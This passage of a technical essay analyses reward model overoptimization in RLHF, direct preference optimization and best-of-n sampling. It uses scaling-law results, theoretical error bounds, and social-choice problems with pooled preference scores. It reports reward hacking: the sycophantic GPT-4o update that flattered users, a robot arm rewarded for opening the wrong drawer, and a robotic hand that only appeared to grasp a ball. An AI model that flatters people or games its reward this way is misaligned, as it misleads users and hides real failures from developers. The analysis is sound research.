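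They attribute the fall in gold reward, and so most of β, to the extremal form. They interpret the difference between α and the slope of the proxy reward as the regressional part. This reading is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They acknowledge that a different kind of noise could also explain the fall. A small share of very large errors is one example. The curves alone don't show which explanation is right.

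Not every imperfect proxy produces a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every response's reward by the same amount. This proxy still ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-n can't lower quality however many responses the developer draws. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in which true reward can instead improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors are concentrated in the responses that optimization favors.

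### When the gold standard is a model

Gao and colleagues measured how far the proxy departed from the gold reward, but the gold reward is also a learned score, and they did not measure how far it departs from what people want. Labelers can reward responses that only look right. In an earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. The proxy and gold models also came from the same GPT-3 family. If they share errors, a policy could exploit those errors to raise both scores, and real quality would start to fall before the gold reward did.

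According to Lambert, Bai and colleagues (2022) split a dataset of human comparisons in two, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model no longer carried over to the other.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses gold reward models from two families and checks them with a judge from a fourth. In its experiments on open models, 41 to 66 percent of the final gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward, so the proxy greatly overstated the improvement. But gold reward leveled off instead of collapsing. The policies may have stopped near the top of a curve like the one Gao and colleagues found, or the curve may never turn down in this setting.

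Other proxies still fail quickly. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained a proxy to predict the numerical scores of a stronger "expert" model. In every round, the policy over-optimized the proxy within 200 steps of reinforcement learning, even after updates had made the proxy agree with the expert again. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was significantly more robust.

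### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, which might seem to leave nothing to over-optimize. The method starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = τ ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + τ ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the method compares two responses. Training adjusts the policy until the remaining term predicts the recorded preferences as well as possible, so the policy contains an implicit reward model.

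*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested this method and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which penalize wrong predictions differently. The experiments used the Reddit task again, with open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of τ. GPT-4 judged how often each policy's summaries beat human-written ones.

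Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With a weak penalty, the policies often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse with more training. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. A penalty on length changed the curves but didn't remove the decline, so length wasn't the only feature the policies exploited.

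Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form they used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that very different policies can fit the same comparisons. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody is shown C. The comparisons imply only that A and B should be equally probable. A policy that writes A and B half the time each fits them perfectly, and so does one that writes C 99.98 percent of the time and A and B 0.01 percent each.

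In a small simulation with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved substantial probability from sequences in the data to sequences that were not. Train's BART forecast also needed a value that the data did not supply, and he chose it himself. In direct preference optimization, the training process sets such values without anyone choosing them.

These experiments again use a model as judge, and Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to test larger policies. Still, the results show that the problem persists without a separate reward model.

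### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Companies seldom publish enough about a deployed model for outsiders to draw such a curve. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one failure in unusual detail. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Lambert describes an exchange in which a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

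OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and adds that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

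Automated evaluations of the new version generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model. The A/B test was a weak safeguard because its metrics included thumbs ratings, the same kind of data that training had rewarded, so it largely measured the proxy again.

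The episode shows that a model trained with a reward based partly on user ratings can change in a harmful way that users' ratings don't reveal. It doesn't show that the ratings caused the change, because the update also altered how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI reports no comparison with a version trained without the new signal. OpenAI says each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. It also says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

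This also isn't clearly a case of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured, in which the reward stays fixed and optimization goes too far. OpenAI changed the reward, and a worse proxy could have produced the same result without any more optimization.

### Success and failure rising together

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A reward model called Robometer scored each attempt from eight images and the instruction. The simulator recorded which drawer had moved, so the researchers didn't need another model to judge the result. Starting from the same policy, they ran training five times with Robometer's score as the reward and five times with the simulator's record.

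| Outcome | Before training | Change with Robometer | Change with simulator's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the middle drawer | 17.2% | +10.2 points | +13.9 points |
| Opened a wrong drawer instead | 14.1% | +10.9 points | +1.6 points |

A developer who looked only at the success rate would have thought training with Robometer had worked. Robometer also appeared accurate, because it gave a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time. But most failures were easy to recognize because the arm had achieved very little. When the arm had opened the wrong drawer, Robometer gave a success a higher score than the failure only 54 percent of the time.

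Luo and colleagues explain the result by applying the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to the robot's attempts. When the penalty is strong and the policy moves only a little, the probability p of an outcome c changes by approximately

ln[p(c) / p₀(c)] ≈ (average reward of c − average reward of all attempts) / τ

An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the policy's current average. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. Optimization replaced those failures with both successes and wrong-drawer attempts.

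Stronger optimization could reverse the gains. In a restricted version of the drawer task, Luo and colleagues let the policy choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, which determined how the arm moved. With one training algorithm, the policy concentrated on the highest-scoring patterns. The arm then mostly tried the wrong drawer and the success rate fell, the usual sign of overoptimization.

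The problem also appeared on a physical robot, in 120 trials for each reward. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials. Policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 percent, and those trained on the simulator's record in 10.0 percent.

The formula needs only attempts by the starting policy, so Luo and colleagues could use it to predict which failures would increase. Its predictions held in all nine studies in which they trained the full policy, and they made seven of those predictions before training. In one task, the arm had to stack a red cube on a block while another cube lay nearby. They correctly predicted in which of three arrangements training would make the arm stack the wrong cube more often. The share of attempts with this error rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

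The same condition applies to language models. Shapira and colleagues (2026), whom Luo and colleagues cite, use it to explain how RLHF increases sycophancy. But someone has to label the harmful outcome before comparing its average score with the rest. OpenAI could have run this check on GPT-4o only if it had already been labeling responses as sycophantic.

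## Why accuracy on the annotated data does not carry over to the optimized policy

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons that they kept out of its training data. If it predicts most of them correctly, they may conclude that a policy that maximizes its scores will be a good one. Robometer usually scored a success above a failure, yet training against it made the robot arm open the wrong drawer more often. The conclusion depends on a chain of claims:

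1. The reward model predicts held-out comparisons well.
2. Its scores are therefore close to the true reward, on average, for responses like those in the comparisons.
3. Its scores are therefore also close to the true reward for the responses that the optimized policy writes.
4. The optimized policy is therefore nearly as good as the best one available.

Assume that the annotators' preferences are the right standard, and let r be the reward that a perfect model of those preferences would give. If the scores really are accurate for the optimized policy's responses, getting from there to a good policy is fairly easy. Let π_g be a good policy that the developer hopes to match, and π̂ the policy with the highest average score. The argument that bounded the planner's regret then gives

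regret ≤ E_g[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r]

where E_g and E_π̂ are averages over the responses that each policy writes. Regret is therefore small if the reward model doesn't greatly undervalue the good policy's responses or overvalue the optimized policy's.

Unlike the good policy, the optimized policy π̂ depends on r̂, and optimization favors responses that r̂ overvalues. Economists trust a prediction only if they fixed the alternatives independently of the estimation error. That condition doesn't hold for π̂, because optimizing against r̂ makes π̂ depend on the error in r̂.

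### What held-out comparisons can establish

Write e = r̂ − r for the error in a response's score. If a pair consists of two independent responses, y and y′, from the reference policy, then

E[(e(y) − e(y′))²] = 2 · Var(e)

An error shared by every response to a prompt cancels when their rewards are compared, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and r̂ predicts the probabilities of held-out choices well, a developer can reasonably conclude that its other errors are small on average for responses like those in the held-out data. The percentage of comparisons that r̂ gets right is weaker evidence, because it depends only on which response scores higher. If r̂ scores an excellent answer above a dangerous one, the comparison counts as correct whether the gap is small or large.

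A small average error on the reference policy's responses does not guarantee a small error on the optimized policy's. Suppose, for example, that 999 in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses are ordinary, with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The remaining one in 1,000 cites a source that doesn't exist. Its true reward is −2, but the reward model gives it 1.16.

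The root-mean-square error is only 0.1. If annotators always chose the better response, the reward model would predict 99.8 percent of comparisons correctly. The table shows the results when a developer uses the model for best-of-n sampling.

| Responses drawn, n | Chosen responses with a false citation | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
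| 17 | 1.7% | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.10 | −0.90 |

The score keeps rising, while the true reward peaks at n = 17 and then falls, as in the curves Gao and colleagues measured. A held-out test would probably not reveal the problem. Real annotators disagree, so suppose the model gets 75 percent of 10,000 test comparisons right, with a standard error of 0.43 percentage points. About 20 of the comparisons would include a false citation, so they could lower the accuracy by at most 0.2 points, which is less than half the standard error.

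The example violates all three conditions for trusting a predicted choice. The search selects responses by their scores, including any errors in those scores. The responses with false citations lie at the edge of what the data cover. The reward model also misses an attribute that matters, which is whether the source exists. These problems would do little harm if the developer only used the model to compare two finished systems that both rarely invent sources.

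### Rare responses and unsupported responses

Suppose a group of responses makes up a share p of what the reference policy writes, and let ε be the root-mean-square error over all its responses. The group contributes p times its own mean squared error to the total, and that contribution can't exceed ε². The root-mean-square error within the group is therefore at most

ε / √p

With ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.3 for a group that makes up a tenth of the responses, 3.2 for one that makes up one in 1,000, and 100 for one that makes up one in a million. There is no limit for responses that the reference policy never produces.

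Rare responses therefore need different treatment from unsupported ones, which the data don't include. A set of 100,000 comparisons would contain about 200 responses with false citations, and a larger set would contain more, so further annotation could correct the error. But more comparisons from the same source wouldn't help with a kind of response that the source never produces. Similarly, longer records of actual trips would eventually include more fast, cheap buses, but they wouldn't include a tram that the city hadn't built.

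A language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, but many sequences are so improbable that nobody will ever sample them. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token sequences that an open reward model would score highly. The reference policy would generate the highest-scoring one they found about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts. The average error over annotated responses puts no useful limit on the error for such a sequence.

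### How far best-of-n can amplify an error

Best-of-n can return a response only if it is among the n draws. The probability of that is at most n times the probability of getting the response in a single draw, so

π_n(y) ≤ n · π₀(y)

where π_n is the policy that results from best-of-n. No response becomes more than n times as probable, and the mean squared error can therefore grow by at most a factor of n. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 under the reference policy, it is at most 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2, when n is 1,000. It can't become infinite, but 3.2 is a huge error if most rewards lie between 0 and 1.

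A slightly stronger limit applies to the average error. When no two responses have the same score, the exact ratio of the two probabilities is

π_n(y) / π₀(y) = n · uⁿ⁻¹

where u is the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower than y. This ratio appears in the proof of the best-of-n formula for KL divergence in Mroueh (2024), *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. With n = 1,000, the very best response becomes 1,000 times as probable. One that beats 99 percent of the others becomes about 23 times less probable, because a sample of 1,000 nearly always contains something that scores higher.

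Averaged over the responses that best-of-n returns, the ratio is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. For any policy, write C for this average ratio. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

average size of error ≤ ε · √C

For n = 1,000, this limit is about 2.2. In the false-citation example, the scores were too high by 2.0 on average, so a reward model's error can come close to the limit.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this kind of inequality to bound the regret of best-of-n relative to a good policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, their bound is

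regret ≲ C_g / n + ε · √n

C_g is the average ratio for the good policy. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain kind of response 1 percent of the time. If the good policy produces only responses of that kind, in the same proportions as the reference policy does, C_g is 100. The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a response as good as the good policy's. The second term rises, because a larger sample is also more likely to include a response with a large error.

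A tighter proof would not remove the second term. For any ε up to 1/4 and any sufficiently large n, Huang and colleagues construct a reference policy, a true reward and a reward model with error at most ε for which regret grows in proportion to ε√n, up to logarithmic factors. The reference policy in this construction covers good responses well.

They also prove a limit that applies to every method of choosing a response using the scores and the reference policy, however much computation it uses. For any such method and any attainable level of C_g from 16 upward, there is a case in which regret is at least

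¼ · ε · √C_g

With ε = 0.1 and C_g = 100, this is 0.25. So a small average error can come with a substantial loss, and a developer can't rule out that loss without also knowing how well the reference policy covers good responses. These are worst cases, in which the errors fall where they do the most damage. The results don't imply that a typical reward model has such errors.

Reinforcement learning has no automatic limit on how far the policy can move, unlike best-of-n, where n sets the limit. Training can push the policy toward always writing the same response, however rare that response was before. Stiennon and colleagues' most heavily optimized policy moved 250 nats, which would take best-of-n more than 10¹⁰⁸ draws.

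If scores have a limited range, a KL penalty limits how much more probable a response can become, but the limit can be enormous. If scores run from 0 to 4 and τ is 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy allows a response to become up to e⁴⁰ (about 2 × 10¹⁷) times as probable. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the annotated data, the corresponding limit on the error under the optimized policy is nearly 50 million points, which is too large to be informative when scores span only 4 points.

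### What KL divergence can guarantee

A developer can get a much better guarantee by assuming that large errors are very rare. Subtract a constant from the scores so that the errors average zero under the reference policy. The errors are sub-Gaussian with scale s if, for every λ,

E_π₀[exp(λe)] ≤ exp(λ²s²/2)

Roughly, this means that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation s.

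The KL-penalized objective can't exceed the logsum τ ln Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/τ) under the reference policy. Putting the error in place of the reward and 1/λ in place of τ shows that, for any policy π,

E_π[e] − KL/λ ≤ (1/λ) · ln E_π₀[exp(λe)] ≤ λs²/2

The average error is therefore at most KL/λ + λs²/2, and this is smallest when λ = √(2·KL)/s. Substituting that value gives

E_π[e] ≤ s · √(2·KL)

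With s = 0.1, the average overestimate is at most 0.34 points for best-of-1,000 (5.9 nats), 0.63 at 20 nats and 2.2 at 250 nats. A developer who knew s could use these bounds to certify that the true reward had improved. For example, if the average score had risen by 1 point at 20 nats, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.37.

Mroueh applies the same inequality to the score itself. If scores are sub-Gaussian with scale σ under the reference policy, no training algorithm can raise the average score by more than σ√(2·KL). This helps explain why Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula starts with a term proportional to √KL. If the scores are normally distributed, the best policy under a KL penalty reaches this limit, and the true reward rises by at least (σ − s)√(2·KL). If s is smaller than σ, the true reward therefore stays above its starting value however far the policy moves from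 the reference.

The value of s can be much larger than the root-mean-square error, which is what held-out comparisons help to measure. In the example of the false citations, the root-mean-square error was 0.1, but s is about 0.85 because one response in 1,000 has an error of 3.16. The limit for best-of-1,000 is therefore 2.9 points, whereas it would be 0.34 if s were 0.1. Estimating s requires knowing about the rarest and largest errors, and a random test set contains few of these.

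### Heavy-tailed errors

For some distributions of errors, s doesn't exist. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

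Their proof makes one very high score slightly more common. Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x³ for every x from 1 upward. These errors have a standard deviation of only 0.87, and errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A policy that makes them occur once in 500 responses raises the average error by 3 points, but its KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.027 nats. Making errors above a million occur once in 500,000 responses also adds 3 points, with a KL divergence of less than 0.0001 nats. Doubling the size of the error halves the frequency needed to add 3 points, and the KL divergence shrinks almost as fast.

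If the true reward is light-tailed, it can hardly change when the policy moves so little. The policy then has a very high score but is no better than before, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. A KL penalty can't exclude such a policy, because the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is nearly zero. But the theorem doesn't show that training would find one. If a policy writes the extreme response only once in 500,000 times, training would almost never sample that response.

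To test whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues generated 16,000 responses with Llama 7B-chat and scored them with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were roughly normal. The same model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens gave an ambiguous result, but no real policy writes random tokens. They also searched for high-scoring sequences, and the best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. A policy that wrote it 1 percent of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02 points while moving more than 13 nats from the reference policy, so this sequence does not let a policy score highly while staying close to the reference.

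These results are reassuring about these models but not conclusive. The tests measured the distribution of scores, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. A sample of 16,000 is also too small to rule out extreme errors that occur once in a million responses, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

### Errors that depend on quality

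Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit when the true reward has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, although they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy tails.

Optimization can fail even when errors average zero at every level of quality and are never heavy-tailed. In one example, quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores responses exactly if their quality is more than one standard deviation from the mean, but makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the rest.

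Responses that score exactly 2 then have an average quality of 0.87, but the average falls to 0.45 for those that score 3 and 0.38 for those that score 6. A score of 6 is about 300,000 times as likely to come from a middling response with a large error as from a response whose quality really is 6, because such responses are so rare. As the score rises without limit, average quality approaches 1, the top of the middling range. Kwa and colleagues mistakenly state that it goes to 0, but even 1 is low for unlimited selection.

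The middling responses in this example make up 68 percent of what the reference policy generates. The failure comes from selection, which picks out the largest errors among ordinary responses. A lack of data on unusual responses doesn't explain it, since the reward model could have been trained on thousands of the middling ones.

### When the reward model has found the right attribute

Missing attributes can't explain every failure either. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a case in which the true reward depends on only one attribute. Each response is a point x with many normally distributed coordinates, and its reward is σ\*(θ · x), where θ is a hidden direction and σ\* is a curve with a maximum. A small neural network must first learn the direction and then the shape of the curve.

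The network can learn the direction from examples weighted by exp(y/τ₁), where y is the noisy reward label, so high-reward examples count more. If τ₁ is too small at this stage, a few misleading examples can dominate. If τ₁ is above a threshold that doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, a constant fraction of the network's units learn the right direction.

Even then, a small error under the reference policy doesn't guarantee a good optimized policy. The exponential in the formula for that policy can turn mild errors at high rewards into large changes in probability. Higuchi and colleagues show that the loss from using r̂ instead of the true reward at a given τ is at most

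(2M/τ) · D · (smallest weighted error of r̂, up to a constant)

M is the largest magnitude of the true reward in the region considered. D measures how well the weighted training examples cover the path between the policy that the true reward would produce and the one that r̂ produces. The error uses the same weighting, so accuracy matters most where rewards are high. The constant appears because adding the same amount to every score leaves the policy unchanged.

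Lowering τ makes the learning problem harder. If σ\* has a simple quadratic peak and the fit uses weights based on the labels, halving τ multiplies the part of the bound that comes from limited data by about 2.6, even if D stays the same. That part shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so offsetting the increase would take about 45 times as much data. The bound is worse when the weights come from an imperfect earlier reward model instead of the labels, because those weights may concentrate on responses that the earlier model overvalued.

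These are upper bounds, so actual losses may grow more slowly. Higuchi and colleagues also report no experiments, and they assume normally distributed inputs and direct, noisy measurements of reward instead of comparisons. The analysis is useful because it sets aside the usual explanation, that the model omits a relevant attribute. An economist who had included the right attribute and lacked only the exact shape of utility would predict well within the range of her data, but a policy that concentrates on the peak of an estimated curve depends heavily on whether that peak is estimated accurately.

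### Is distance from the data the cause?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the common explanation that overoptimization is caused by responses far from the annotated data. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy by direct preference optimization, using three strengths of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and then trained each version further on school mathematics problems. The reward was the average score of three reward models, each fitted to a different resample of the same preference data. The true standard was the share of correct answers.

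The distance measure compares the reward model's internal representation of each response with the center of its training data. Responses from the policy with the strongest penalty were closer to the center (0.163) than those from the policy with the weakest (0.175). Yet the three reward models disagreed more about the strongest-penalty policy, with an average standard deviation in their scores of 2.09, compared with 1.80 for the weakest. A measure of cumulative damage from optimizing the score was also higher for the strongest-penalty policy, at 146 compared with 31.

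This is weak evidence. Sahoo and colleagues tested only three penalty strengths and one family of models, and three results fall into a perfect order by chance one time in six. The penalty setting also affected the second stage of training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a cautious starting point from that of a stronger penalty later. They measured distance before the second stage, but the disagreement figures come from the second stage, so they didn't establish that the optimized responses were close to the data. A response can also be close to the center of the data and still be unlike any individual example.

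The damage measure has problems too. It subtracts growth in accuracy from growth in the score, each relative to its starting value, and counts only positive differences. In the run with the weakest penalty, the difference reached −3 million, which suggests that a starting value was close to zero. By the measure's definition, a negative difference means that accuracy grew more than the score, but Sahoo and colleagues interpret the mostly negative differences as a sign that the score overstated performance.

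Their explanation is also doubtful. They argue that a stronger penalty makes the policy's responses less varied, but the measured variety was nearly the same in all three versions. The proof in their appendix was meant to support this argument, but it shows that a stronger penalty should make responses more varied.

Luo and colleagues' robot is better evidence that a reward model can be wrong even when the policy stays close to the data. Opening the wrong drawer was already a common failure before training, so any reasonable sample would have included it, yet Robometer overvalued it. As the policy moves away from the data, the largest possible error grows, but the actual error depends on what the reward model learned.

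### Pretrained features

Reward models learn from much more than the annotated comparisons, because they start from a pretrained network that already has features distinguishing polite answers from rude ones and working code from broken code. A response that shares almost no phrases with any annotated response may still have a familiar combination of features. If so, the reward model has to extrapolate much less than the count of 10⁹⁴⁰ possible sequences suggests.

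The reply is right about the count. Reward models are useful on new text, which they could not be if they treated every sequence as unrelated to the others. Better generalization may also explain why Gao and colleagues could optimize against larger proxy reward models for longer before gold reward fell.

Pretraining supplies the features, but the comparisons have to determine how much each one matters. If the features stayed fixed, the variance formula for two buses, d′Σd, would also apply to two responses, so the score would be uncertain in any direction in which the annotated responses barely differed. Suppose all the annotated answers cite real sources. The network may have a feature that detects invented ones, but the comparisons provide no evidence for giving it a negative weight. An optimizer could then move the policy toward inventing sources if doing so raised the score at all.

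Developers usually judge how well a reward model generalizes by its accuracy on comparisons from new topics or other language models. These tests extend the range in which developers can trust the scores. But the choice of test responses doesn't depend on the reward model's scores, so the tests measure average error on a wider set of responses, not error on the highest-scoring ones.

Experiments that do select responses by score still find overoptimization in pretrained reward models, including Gao and colleagues' proxies. Huang and colleagues used an open reward model called OASST to choose among answers to school mathematics problems, and the accuracy of the chosen answers first rose and then fell as they drew more answers. Pretraining may allow more optimization before accuracy peaks, but a developer can find the peak only by judging responses that the optimization has selected.

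## Predicting choices correctly and ranking welfare wrongly

Suppose a reward model had no such errors and could predict exactly what share of annotators prefers each of any two responses, including responses written by an optimized policy. A policy that maximized the model's score could still leave people worse off on average. To infer welfare from choice probabilities, an economist must also know the marginal utility of income, and people's choices must reveal what matters to their welfare. Reward models rarely meet the first condition because they include no price. The second can fail even when everyone judges well, because a single score for a whole population loses information about how much each person cares.

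### A score without a price

A reward is a log-odds score, so a one-point gap means that 73 percent of annotators prefer the higher-scoring answer, whether they are comparing two limericks or two answers about a drug dose, where much more is at stake. The two gaps represent equal differences in utility only if the random part of utility has the same variance in both cases, and annotators who know little about drugs may well choose more erratically between the dose answers.

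A developer could convert scores into money, as economists do, by asking people to choose between answers with different prices, such as a better answer for 50 cents and a worse one for free. If each dollar added to the price lowered the score by 0.5, a gain of one point would be worth $2. But the payments would have to be real, and the people choosing would have to use the answers themselves and be able to recognize a good one. Hired annotators judge text for other people, so they would not be harmed by an answer that gave the wrong dose of a drug. People can also misjudge what they see, as when evaluators rewarded a robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

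Rawat is cautious about treating a learned reward as a measure of welfare. Many reward functions can explain the same choices, and an analyst needs further assumptions, or choices from other environments, to narrow them down. The learned reward also depends on who the labelers are and whether they answer attentively and honestly. He describes the work connecting reward learning to structural econometrics as an emerging literature of working papers.

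A learned reward also has no fixed level across prompts, and Rawat's worked example shows how that can mislead. The owner of a machine can keep its engine or replace it. Keeping the engine is worth 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and replacing it is worth −0.5 at either. Rawat computes the best policy under a KL penalty and then recovers a reward from it with the formula behind direct preference optimization. The recovered values of keeping the engine are 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high mileage, which reverses their order. The differences between keeping and replacing are still exactly right, at 1.5 and 0.7. A developer who used such scores to find out which users a language model serves worst could therefore pick the wrong ones, even if the scores predicted every user's choices correctly.

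### One score for two groups

Pooling people's choices can produce a wrong welfare ranking even within a single prompt. Suppose response A has 2 more units of utility than response B for 60 percent of people and 4 fewer for the other 40 percent, and everyone chooses according to the logit formula.

| | Utility of A minus utility of B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent of people | +2 | 88.1% |
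| 40 percent of people | −4 | 1.8% |
| Average over everyone | −0.4 | 53.6% |
| Pooled model | +0.14 | 53.6% |

The pooled model has one number to fit, the score gap between A and B. With a gap of ln(0.536/0.464), or about 0.14, it predicts the 53.6 percent share exactly. It also ranks A above B, even though B gives people more utility on average.

The discrepancy comes from the shape of the logistic curve. A person who prefers B by 2 units chooses it 88 percent of the time, and one who prefers it by 4 units chooses it 98 percent of the time. Doubling the strength of the preference adds only 10 percentage points, so the minority's stronger feelings barely affect the share. If the probability of a choice rose in a straight line with utility, we could calculate the average utility difference from the share.

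An economist who only has to forecast the share can ignore the error in the welfare ranking. Her forecast is right, and people still choose for themselves, so those who dislike A take B. The ranking matters once somebody uses it to choose for everyone. If A and B were bus services and the city had to cut one, the average person would lose 1.68 units from cutting B and 1.28 from cutting A, according to the logsum formula applied to each group. The pooled model puts these losses at 0.62 and 0.77, so a planner who relied on it would wrongly cut B.

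A developer who trains a policy on the score makes that kind of choice for every user. Suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often. With a KL penalty of τ = 0.1, the optimized policy writes A 81 percent of the time, and average utility falls by 0.12 units. With τ = 0.05, it writes A 95 percent of the time, and average utility falls by 0.18 units. If the developer had trained on the true averages with τ = 0.1, the policy would have written A only 2 percent of the time, and average utility would have risen by 0.19 units.

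Collecting more comparisons wouldn't correct the error, because the developer would still find a gap of 0.14. A held-out test wouldn't reveal it, because no model that ignores who is choosing can predict these choices more accurately. Average utility falls from the start of training, so the developer can't avoid the loss by stopping early.

### Averages and majorities

The example assumes that utilities can be compared and averaged across people. Logit measures each person's utility in units of that person's own noise, so a gap of 4 units may mean that someone cares a lot or only that she chooses consistently. Suppose the minority's random utilities vary half as much as the majority's. The choices would be the same, but the minority's 4 units would equal 2 of the majority's, so the average would become +0.4 and A would be better after all.

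*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) defends averaging with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Under his conditions, which include treating everyone symmetrically and obeying the usual axioms for choice under risk, social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities. But Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose among gambles, and the paper acknowledges that its own utilities describe choices among outcomes that involve no risk. The theorem therefore supports averaging but doesn't show that logit utilities are the right ones to average.

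Measuring gains in money replaces this assumption with another, that a dollar matters equally to everyone. Suppose the majority would pay $2 each for A, and the minority, who are poorer, would pay only $1 each for B, even though B matters more to them than A does to the majority. Total willingness to pay then favors A by 80 cents per person. Dollar amounts can be compared across people, but adding them up gives more weight to people who have more money.

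A critic could reject averaging and say that A should win because 60 percent of people prefer it. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) takes roughly this position, since it treats the majority's choice as the intended outcome of training. The objection is serious, and choice data can't settle whether strong preferences should count for more than weak ones.

It doesn't justify the pooled score, however, because that score doesn't follow the majority either. If the 60 percent preferred A by only 0.2 units, A's share would drop to 34 percent and the pooled model would rank B higher. Strength of preference affects the score while people's choices are still uncertain, but once those choices are nearly certain, any further strength has little effect.

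With more than two responses, the ranking also depends on which other responses annotators saw. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses accordingly. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. B beats A 40 percent of the time and C every time, an average of 70 percent. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score, although a majority prefers A to both alternatives. Without C in the data, A would have scored higher than B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows more generally that, without a KL penalty, a policy optimized against a Bradley–Terry reward produces the Borda winner, the response with the best average record against the others.

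### How much pairwise data can reveal

A developer who wants to maximize average utility cannot always identify the better option from choice data, whatever the fitting method. If everyone in a population prefers A by 0.14 units, 53.6 percent choose A, the same share as in the divided population above, but here the average favors A. If each person makes only one comparison, the data from the two populations are indistinguishable.

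Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can cost. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and people choose by a logit formula in which β multiplies the differences. Distortion is the best attainable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case over populations. With one comparison per person and no KL constraint, every method has a distortion of at least

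(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

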